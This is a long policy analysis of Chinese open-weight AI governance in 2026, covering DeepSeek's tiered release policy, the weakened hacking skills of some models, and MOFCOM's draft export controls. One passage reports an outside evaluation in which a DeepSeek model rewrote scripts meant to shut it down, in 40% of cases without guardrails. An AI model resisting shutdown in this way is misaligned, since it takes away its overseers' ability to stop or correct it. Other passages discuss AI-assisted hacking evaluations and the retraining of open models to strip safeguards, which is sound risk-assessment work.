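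Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive material from the training data is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect. His company reviewed Hy4, so he has a professional interest in such work. Filtering is less promising for hacking than for biology, because a thorough filter would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming.

Tencent and Moonshot could show how durable the reduction in hacking ability is by retraining a copy of the weakened model on hacking tasks and publishing its scores before and after. If a week of retraining restored most of the lost ability, the reduction would protect against little more than careless users.

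Removing offensive knowledge from open models may also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the July break-in because, CBS News reports, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. An open model without offensive knowledge might not refuse such a request but might analyze the code less well. Companies that claim to have improved a model's defensive skills should therefore test it on real incidents like this one.

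### Closed flagships at Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, but it still releases some models openly. On 4 December, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared alongside news that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. By the usual naming convention, this model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at each step, so it is much smaller than Kimi K3.

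Most developers can still adapt a Qwen model on their own machines, but customers who want the strongest one have to go through Alibaba. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed from the start.

Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from making altered copies, unless someone steals the weights. But withholding them is weak evidence that the developer was worried about misuse. Alibaba had withheld some of its strongest models before, and its large cloud business earns more when customers can't run the flagship elsewhere. Closed release also makes outside testing harder, because researchers can examine the model only through Alibaba's service. A company that withheld weights for safety could make that explanation more convincing by publishing the test results behind its decision.

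### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek explained its reasons much more fully in a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, published on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions for releasing them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is the best detailed account.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses a model separately in each area, so a high overall ranking doesn't by itself put a model in the top tier. It also assesses open-weight release separately from access through its website and API.

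In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the level of the frontier models. Let *c* be the candidate's ability in one area, *O* that of the strongest open-weight reference model, and *F* the frontier level. The tiers are then:

- **L1:** *c* < *O*
- **L2:** *O* ≤ *c* < *F*
- **L3:** *c* ≥ *F*

DeepSeek may offer an L1 model as a service and publish its weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.

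At L2, DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis" of how close the model comes to an unacceptable level of risk. It must apply its safeguards strictly, give priority to those that still work after publication, and get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee. To publish the weights, it must also complete a test without guardrails and consider a staged release.

At L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default. It may publish them only if the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally.

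If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it can then pause, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive but shows no tendency to differently from one that does deceive (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is reasonable for a model that people use as released, but it is much less reassuring for misuse, because an attacker can train an open model to have whatever tendencies they want.

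刘 and TechNode both report that every model DeepSeek intends to release openly must be tested in all four areas without service-level safeguards. This is an important advance on R1, for which results without those safeguards appeared eight months late. DeepSeek now considers the conditions downloaders will face when deciding whether to release a model.

For each harm it identifies, the company records how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain these judgements are and why, how much risk the new model adds, and how much risk has accumulated over successive releases. The final entry lets the company note a gradual build-up that a comparison with the last open model would miss.

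DeepSeek also lists safeguards at several stages. It checks the sources of its training data and filters the text, then trains the model on examples of good behaviour. Its hosted service adds filters around the model. For open weights, DeepSeek relies on documentation, licence terms that forbid the listed harms, and attention to public reports and complaints after release. The documentation will help honest companies, but criminals will ignore the licence, and DeepSeek can't recall a published model if it receives complaints. The data filtering might help more, if it removes specialised knowledge about weapons as well as low-quality or offensive text.

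Every general-purpose release is to come with a model card that names the risk areas assessed, summarises the results, including those of outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for the release. This would give the public, at the time of release, the kind of information that was missing for R1 and GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek seems to have drawn on existing Chinese work. Its list of the benefits of open weights is almost the same as the one in Tse and colleagues' November framework, and in the same order, from faster academic research to less dependence on any single point of failure. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, to test one of its models. But DeepSeek went beyond the framework by including loss of control in its assessment of open weights, and it replaced a general judgement about tiers with a rule outsiders can understand.

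### A model in two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and tested it without the service's filters. The scores in this example are invented. In biology, the new model scores 55, below both the strongest open model at 60 and the frontier at 80, so it is in L1. In hacking, it scores 74, above both the strongest open model at 50 and the frontier at 70, so it is in L3.

DeepSeek can't release the model's biological abilities without its hacking abilities, since the same weights produce both, so the hacking result determines whether it can release the weights. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website and API if the safeguards there reduced the risk enough.

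DeepSeek would need to show a margin of safety before publishing the weights. Suppose its red line is a complete attack on a well-defended company network without human help, which takes 20 steps in DeepSeek's test. The model reaches step 12 on average, which leaves a margin of eight steps, but the average may be misleading. Kimi K3's average run in the joint British and American test stopped about halfway, yet one run completed the whole attack. Since an attacker can easily try many times, DeepSeek should base its margin on the model's best attempts and allow for better tools and further training.

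If the margin is too small, DeepSeek could remove some of the model's hacking ability. Suppose this lowers its score to 62, between the strongest open model and the frontier. The model is now in L2 for hacking, so DeepSeek may publish the weights if the committee approves and the other conditions are met. But a skilled team might be able to retrain the published model and raise its score back to 72, which would put it in L3 again.

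A test without service-level safeguards would not reveal this problem, because it removes the filters around the model but leaves the model's training unchanged. In the worst-case analysis that Tse and colleagues recommend, evaluators also retrain the model as an attacker would. If DeepSeek only removes the filters when it tests, it could put a model in too low a tier while following its own rules.

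Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) was the first outside evaluation of a DeepSeek model under a similar scheme. It compared the model with and without added guardrails, but the testers worked through an API and could not alter the weights. The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in every area it assessed. By that comparison, DeepSeek would have placed the model in L1 under the new policy and been free to publish the weights. The policy's strict tiers will be tested only when DeepSeek has a stronger model.

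### Who checks the margin

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they may invite outside experts. No weights at L2 or above can be published without the committee's approval.

Bringing these people together is useful because safety staff can object before the engineers have promised a release date. But all of the regular members work for a company that gains from publishing. DeepSeek chooses the reference models, sets the red lines, measures the margin and decides whether it is large enough. It must record the margin internally, but outsiders can't use an internal record to check the calculation. A summary in the model card might not be enough to check it either, and readers would see it only after the weights were released.

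刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 raises the more practical problem that the margin is hard to quantify at all. A company could fairly reply that some details of a dangerous ability should stay secret, but it could still show the complete record to an independent evaluator and let them publish whether the margin was adequate.

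DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI had some of the necessary features. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. But Concordia AI published its report in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name, and an evaluator with no power over the timing can't stop a release, even if its findings can embarrass the company.

Researchers can also test published models without the developer's help. Fangcun AI examined V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Such tests are more independent than a commissioned report, but they rely on public access, so they can't inform the first decision to release.

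### When rivals move the reference points

DeepSeek's tiers are relative to the strongest open model, so a model can change tier while its abilities stay the same. For example, a DeepSeek model that scores 55 in hacking when the strongest open model scores 50 would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. If Moonshot published a model scoring 60 before the committee met, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1.

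This is partly reasonable, since DeepSeek's model adds less risk when attackers can already download Moonshot's stronger one. But overall risk has risen, and DeepSeek now has fewer obligations. A less careful competitor can therefore loosen DeepSeek's rules even if their wording stays the same.

The effect is limited because a model in L1 is weaker than the strongest open model and so can't raise that reference point. If every developer had the same policy and measured honestly, only releases that had gone through a red-line analysis could surpass the best open model. The danger comes from developers with no such policy. DeepSeek might notice the problem from its record of cumulative risk, but the L1 rule doesn't require it to compare an L1 model with a fixed red line.

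A weaker model could still help attackers who want to try thousands of targets if it is as cheap to run as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but a comparison of scores alone would put it in L1.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States. As long as American companies keep improving at the usual speed, DeepSeek may rarely reach L3. Because the frontier keeps moving, a model that would have been in L3 in January could be in L2 by July. The policy is therefore stricter for a model that catches up quickly than for an equally capable model that arrives later.

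An American slowdown could reverse this. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. If the frontier stopped advancing for long enough, Chinese models would reach it and more of them would fall into L3. ChinaTalk cautions that Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn a great deal from new American models and there would be fewer of them.

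The L3 threshold also depends on which models count as the frontier. Anthropic's Mythos is far better at hacking than most other models, but only selected users can access it. If DeepSeek included Mythos, the threshold would be very high, and a model as good as any available to the public might fall below it. Excluding Mythos would make L3 apply sooner. To guard against misuse, it would be safer to exclude models that attackers can't access.

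DeepSeek could reduce these problems by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what its competitors had released. It would have to revise that level as defences improved, but a competitor's release would not automatically change it.

### Why companies changed their practice

The simplest explanation is that the models have become more capable. In 2025, Chinese open models had modest enough hacking skills that a developer might reasonably have thought a detailed policy unnecessary. By autumn 2026, an open model had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and a group of hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The companies have also concentrated on hacking, where the evidence of harm is clearest.

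Developers were also expecting rules. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on certain dangerous AI tools and on some leading models, and Ding and Anderson connect the weakened models to this proposal. They also report that in early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing isn't cutting off open models for now but is making clear that it can. A company that already has a committee, test records and a way to reduce a model's hacking skills will be better prepared if officials start to ask for them.

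The October draft can't be the whole cause, because Z.ai had already delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and warned affected organisations before the ministry published the draft. Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after the draft, which left little time to retrain a large model on new data, so Tencent probably started the work earlier or made the changes late in training. Companies might still have acted on rumours before any draft existed. Webster notes that observers had speculated since R1 that the government would eventually push developers towards closed models.

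Commercial motives best explain the closed flagship models. Alibaba can charge for a model that customers can't download, and it did so before regulators showed much interest. DeepSeek wants to keep publishing weights, so its commercial motive would be to maintain political support for open models, which they need abroad as well as at home. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging "real and distinct risks". That case is easier to defend when a developer can point to written limits. DeepSeek's policy may well serve this purpose and also prevent some bad releases.

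European law may have influenced the wording. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open ones, and the EU's code of practice singles out nearly the same four dangers as DeepSeek. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek notes that people call these dangers either systemic or frontier risks, and it chose "systemic", the European term. The European AI Office selected Concordia AI, whose work DeepSeek evidently knew, as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

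However, neither 程 nor 刘 mentions European law in their accounts of the policy, and DeepSeek could have taken the vocabulary from Concordia AI or the international literature. The European requirements also do little to explain why Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking skills in particular. The requirements may have influenced how DeepSeek described its risks, but the evidence that they caused the change is weak.

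It is harder to tell whether companies are responding to growing capability or to expected Chinese controls, because both would lead them to take precautions against hacking first. Biology may provide a better test. If companies are responding mainly to what their models can do, they should begin to filter biological data and delay biologically capable models as soon as their tests give cause for concern, even where no rule requires it. If they are responding mainly to the government, they should limit their precautions to what the final export controls cover.

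## What the government has proposed to restrict, and why

The export controls that companies expected are still in draft. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to ban or require licences for the export of 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest Chinese models. The draft would also let developers keep publishing such weights with little delay, so observers disagree about what the ministries want.

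### Powers that existed before the draft

China's binding AI rules mainly aim to control political content, and they mostly cover what services show the public in China. They do little to control model weights that a foreign programmer downloads, and they give officials no particular reason to ask whether those weights would help someone attack a hospital or grow a virus. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a provision that brought AI governance into statute but set no detailed duties. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing a draft.

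Export law gives officials more direct power over a release. A guide for AI companies by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), describes two parallel regimes. The first, under the Export Control Law, covers specified "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The second, under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, uses a catalogue that the two ministries maintain. Exporters may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence for those listed as restricted. They may export other technologies without a licence but must file the contract with the authorities.

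The catalogue dates from 2001 and mostly concerns industrial processes. In July 2025, the ministries added a method of making battery cathodes and removed some building techniques, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. AI entered the list in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* reports that MOFCOM restricted interactive AI interfaces and technology for recommending content to individual users. TikTok depends on such recommendations, so ByteDance could hardly have sold the app to an American buyer without Beijing's consent.

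Officials can also intervene in company sales and restrict staff travel. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore (ChinaTalk, 2026). MOFCOM examined the sale, and then the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, led a security review that ended with the deal being reversed. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. But the government used none of these powers to stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

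### The July meetings and TC260's draft rules

In July 2026 Reuters reported that over the previous month MOFCOM had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型*, which relays the report, adds that NDRC officials took part and that the talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and unreleased models. Reuters's three anonymous sources said that any limits might apply only to future models and that officials had not settled their content or timing.

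The officials also considered making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology, and barring certain investors from Chinese AI start-ups. They worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, against China. They and Chinese security companies agreed that China needed a comparable system of its own. The account describes concerns about a rival's closed model and the loss of Chinese technology, but does not mention criminals using Chinese open models.

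On 21 July, four days after Xi urged countries to encourage open source, the Financial Times reported that the consultations were continuing and included chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The United States had set a precedent for limiting hosted models in June, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The department later lifted those restrictions. MOFCOM's October draft is less restrictive in this respect because it leaves hosted access alone. The ministry says it listened to the main companies beforehand, and they had good reason to defend their foreign customers.

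TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has meanwhile been drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. These rules could specify what developers should test before publishing a model and what companies should check before building on another developer's weights. An export catalogue can't do this, because it only lets MOFCOM decide whether a technology may leave the country. TC260's rules would have more force if MOFCOM asked for proof of compliance before issuing a licence, but the ministry does not mention such a link in its explanation of the October draft.

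### What Announcement 48 would ban and what it would license

The draft, Announcement 48 of 2026, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies. MOFCOM says companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely.

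The proposed bans cover technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code. They also cover high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. No licence is available for a prohibited technology, whoever the customer is.

The restricted technologies are more varied. They include the core technology of very large or leading models, AI tools for finding software flaws, and agents that reach set levels of autonomy and reliability. The list also covers computing clusters and designs for advanced AI chips and memory chips. ChinaTalk was surprised to find an item on China's minority languages. Its inclusion suggests that the older concern with political control also influenced this list.

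For large models, "core technology" includes the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for making training more efficient or answers faster. A company that keeps its weights in China but teaches a foreign partner how it trained them might therefore need a licence.

### The three tests for a large model

A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

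- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities are at a "global leading level", which a note to the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data" to be restricted. The internet regulator defines this broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the restricted models as those that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News does not mention this condition for the size test. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed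 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists models trained on important data "as well as" those that meet the technical thresholds.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's account of the annex shows that, contrary to Bloomberg, a model doesn't have to meet both the size and important-data tests to be restricted. Training on important data is a separate ground for restriction, with its own exemptions, and the firm warns that a model that qualifies for one of these exemptions may still be restricted under the other tests. That warning would make no sense if a model had to meet both conditions. Moonshot therefore can't escape the size test by showing that it used no important data, and a small model could be restricted because of its training data alone.

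A model is exempt from the data test if the public can lawfully obtain the important data. It is also exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in its field, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials count in tokens, 0.1% of a model's 30 trillion training tokens would be 30 billion, as much text as 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, so the other three conditions matter a good deal.

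Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the draft's parameter threshold, so its core technology would qualify as restricted regardless of its training cost or ranking. But its weights have been public since July, and the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. In practice, the rule would apply to whatever Moonshot has not published about K3, and to a successor of similar size.

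The compute test gives a very different result. Developers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters that are active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Consider an invented model with 50 billion active parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens:

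6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is 9% of the threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. But if the model had 2.5 trillion parameters in total, it would still be restricted, because the parameter test is based on total parameters and meeting one test is enough.

The compute threshold does not yet restrict anything in China, where chips are scarce. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. The largest training runs came to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law SB 53 both use the same number.

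ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model is that large, though their next ones may be. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Because developers choose how many parameters a model has, one that wanted to avoid the rule could stop at 1.9 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects that some may try.

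The top-ten test is much harder both to avoid and to apply. Its note refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, without naming any. A model might qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests it receives worldwide, its safety or the efficiency of its training. Ranking bodies often disagree, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. Including safety is odd, since a developer could bring its model under the controls by making it safer than its rivals' models.

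None of the three tests directly measures what an attacker could do with the model. If ChinaTalk's figures for Z.ai are right, GLM-5.3 falls below both numerical thresholds, even though it came close to the leading American models in hacking. It would then be restricted as a large model only if officials relied on a ranking.

### The cyber provisions

The draft's separate cyber items deal more directly with hacking. They would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it, which can help a virus get past software that looks for known versions. They would only restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, which also has legitimate uses. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this restriction applies only when the technology meets set conditions.

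It is less clear how these items apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. The firm advises companies to judge a product by its technical measurements, actual capabilities, intended use and the wording of each item, rather than by its name. ARTEX, the software that directed the October attacks in 14 countries, fits the cyber items more easily than the DeepSeek model it ran on, because it was designed to break into networks. But copies of ARTEX already circulate, and the public-domain exclusion covers all the AI items, so even technology of a prohibited kind may fall outside the controls once enough people have it.

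Whether an open-weight developer could publish a capable general model depends largely on which cyber item officials apply. They would bar publication if they treated the model as technology for generating malicious code, but would require only the draft's easier licence for open releases if they treated it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities.

### Publishing, hosting and registering

The draft's effect on restricted technology depends heavily on how a company delivers the technology. According to MOFCOM's answers, reproduced by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the distinction depends on whether the technology itself leaves China, not whether foreigners can use it.

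| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers access through an API, website or app | not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | not a technology export |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | export, can qualify for automatic licensing |
| Publishes the weights | export, automatic licensing |
| Delivers the weights to one foreign customer | export, ordinary licence |

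Under automatic licensing, officials approve the export more or less as soon as the company reports it. Anyone who downloads the weights afterwards is using public technology, which the catalogue does not cover, so one automatic licence could permanently remove a model from the catalogue's restrictions.

Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to run a new 3-trillion-parameter Chinese model on its own servers. To sell the bank a private copy, the developer needs an ordinary licence, which MOFCOM may refuse. If the developer posts the same weights on Hugging Face instead, it gets an automatic licence, and the bank can download them like anyone else. A company that expected a refusal would therefore have a reason to publish, unless the ministry chose to withhold some automatic licences.

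MOFCOM does not say whether the easier treatment extends to prohibited technology. It probably doesn't, because a ban would achieve very little if companies could avoid it by giving the technology away.

The exemption for lightweight versions is also vague. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry has not defined the term in detail, so a company can't be sure how far it must shrink a model. A skilled user may be able to extract the weights from a phone or laptop, so the exemption could in effect allow companies to release weaker open-weight models.

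The licensing rules are only proposals, but since 16 October anyone exporting a technology named in the draft has had to register the export with MOFCOM first, even if the transfer had already begun. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered. They must register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or bring its owner under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The foreign-control case would cover a sale like that of Manus.

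The registration form has questions about the recipient, the end use and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that the last question may be aimed at open release, which involves no contract with a particular customer. It also finds no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration informs MOFCOM of an export, but MOFCOM has not yet claimed the power to refuse a licence under the new items.

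Some companies complied within days. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. State media had an interest in showing that the procedure was easy. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it either considered itself covered by another test, such as the top-ten ranking, or registered to be safe. Either possibility suggests the draft will affect more companies than the parameter count implies.

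ChinaTalk warns that companies might rush to release large models before the final rules take effect, since any model public by then is exempt. Automatic licensing weakens this incentive, but a developer who doubts that the final text will be as generous would still have reason to rush. Public consultation closed on 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the duty to register presumably remained in force.

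### Preventing misuse, keeping an asset or gaining leverage

According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, MOFCOM fears that malicious groups could use technology that generates harmful code to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and it wants AI to remain under human control. The proposed cyber bans fit these stated concerns well, as does the exemption for hosted services, where the developer keeps control.

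Automatic licensing for open releases does not fit a government chiefly worried about criminals, which would scrutinize those releases most closely because they give criminals their own copies. The parameter and compute tests also match that concern poorly, since they can restrict a harmless large model and miss a small, dangerous one. The draft would ban the export of certain pathogen technology, which the ministry justifies on biosafety grounds, but none of ChinaTalk's groupings of the AI items covers biological design.

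A different explanation is that the government wants to keep valuable technology at home. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cites Chinese analysts on "preventing the outflow of core technologies", now that China exports technology as well as importing it. ChinaTalk considers the items on large models, chips and computing clusters to be mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data and hacking mainly about state security. It notes that Xi does not separate the two, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The travel curbs on AI staff and the July talks about leaks also make most sense as attempts to protect valuable technology.

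Automatic licensing of open releases can fit this explanation, even though publishing weights gives part of the asset away. The ministry also offers automatic licences to companies that build their own computing centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or do joint research with foreign resources. In all these cases, Chinese developers get something they lack at home. They also do so through open release, which leaves the training code and data private. The ministry may have concluded that China gains more than it loses from published weights, but would lose a lot by selling the methods that produced them.

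The third reading is that Beijing wants leverage over other countries. The catalogue has served this purpose before. ChinaTalk describes its recent additions as a list of industries in which the rest of the world depends on China, such as rare earths and battery materials. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors contradicted the ministry, telling Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". He took it as a signal that steadier relations with the West would not stop Beijing from acting. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls, but names no official who gives that reason. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia offers a milder version, that China is responding to Western sovereignty requirements for AI and other key technologies.

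One provision supports the idea of leverage fairly directly. MOFCOM promises to make it easier to export technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. Beijing can use that promise to reward countries that join. The ministry could also offer to relax the controls in talks with Washington, whatever its reason for drafting them.

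But China has leverage only if customers have no alternative. Sinica, a media outlet on China, published an account of a pilot study in which researchers tried to identify technologies that China should restrict. Their criteria included Chinese global leadership, a lack of substitutes elsewhere and tolerable harm to China itself. Rare earth processing meets these criteria well. Chinese AI models meet them much less well, because a foreign company that can't get the newest one can pay for a better closed American model or keep using an older Chinese one that nobody can recall. China leads in open-weight models, which gives it some influence over people who need to run a strong model themselves. To exploit that lead, the government would have to stop new open releases, but the draft makes them easy.

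The desire to keep an asset therefore best explains the provisions on large models, while fear of misuse explains the bans on attack technology. The government might use the catalogue as leverage, but leverage is less plausible as the main reason for these items. The ministries may also want different things. If MOFCOM ever denied automatic treatment to an open release because of its hacking ability, the case that fear of misuse is a real motive would be much stronger. A refusal based on commercial secrets would weaken that case.

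### Whether Beijing has settled on tiers

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argue that Beijing is converging on tiered governance, in which ordinary models stay open and the state reviews or restricts stronger ones. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided what to do when openness and control conflict.

Announcement 48 seems to support Cheung and Wang. It sorts technology into prohibited, restricted and free categories, and it resembles the scholars' proposals closely enough that officials could have drawn on the same ideas. The ministry describes its approach as graded and classified. On this evidence, a return to treating all models alike is unlikely.

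For open weights, the difference between the tiers is still small. The developer of a 3-trillion-parameter model would have to report its release and obtain an automatic licence, while the developer of a small ordinary model would not. Neither would have to show the ministry what an attacker could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. A meaningful tier for dangerous open models would need such a test and an official who could act on the result.

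Webster's view is therefore the better guide to open release. The ministries have agreed on how to sort technologies and on a few things that nobody should export, but they have put off deciding whether a developer may openly release a very capable model. They will be able to see from the registration records how often developers want to do so. TC260's rules might eventually provide a test for these cases, if MOFCOM chooses to make a licence depend on it.
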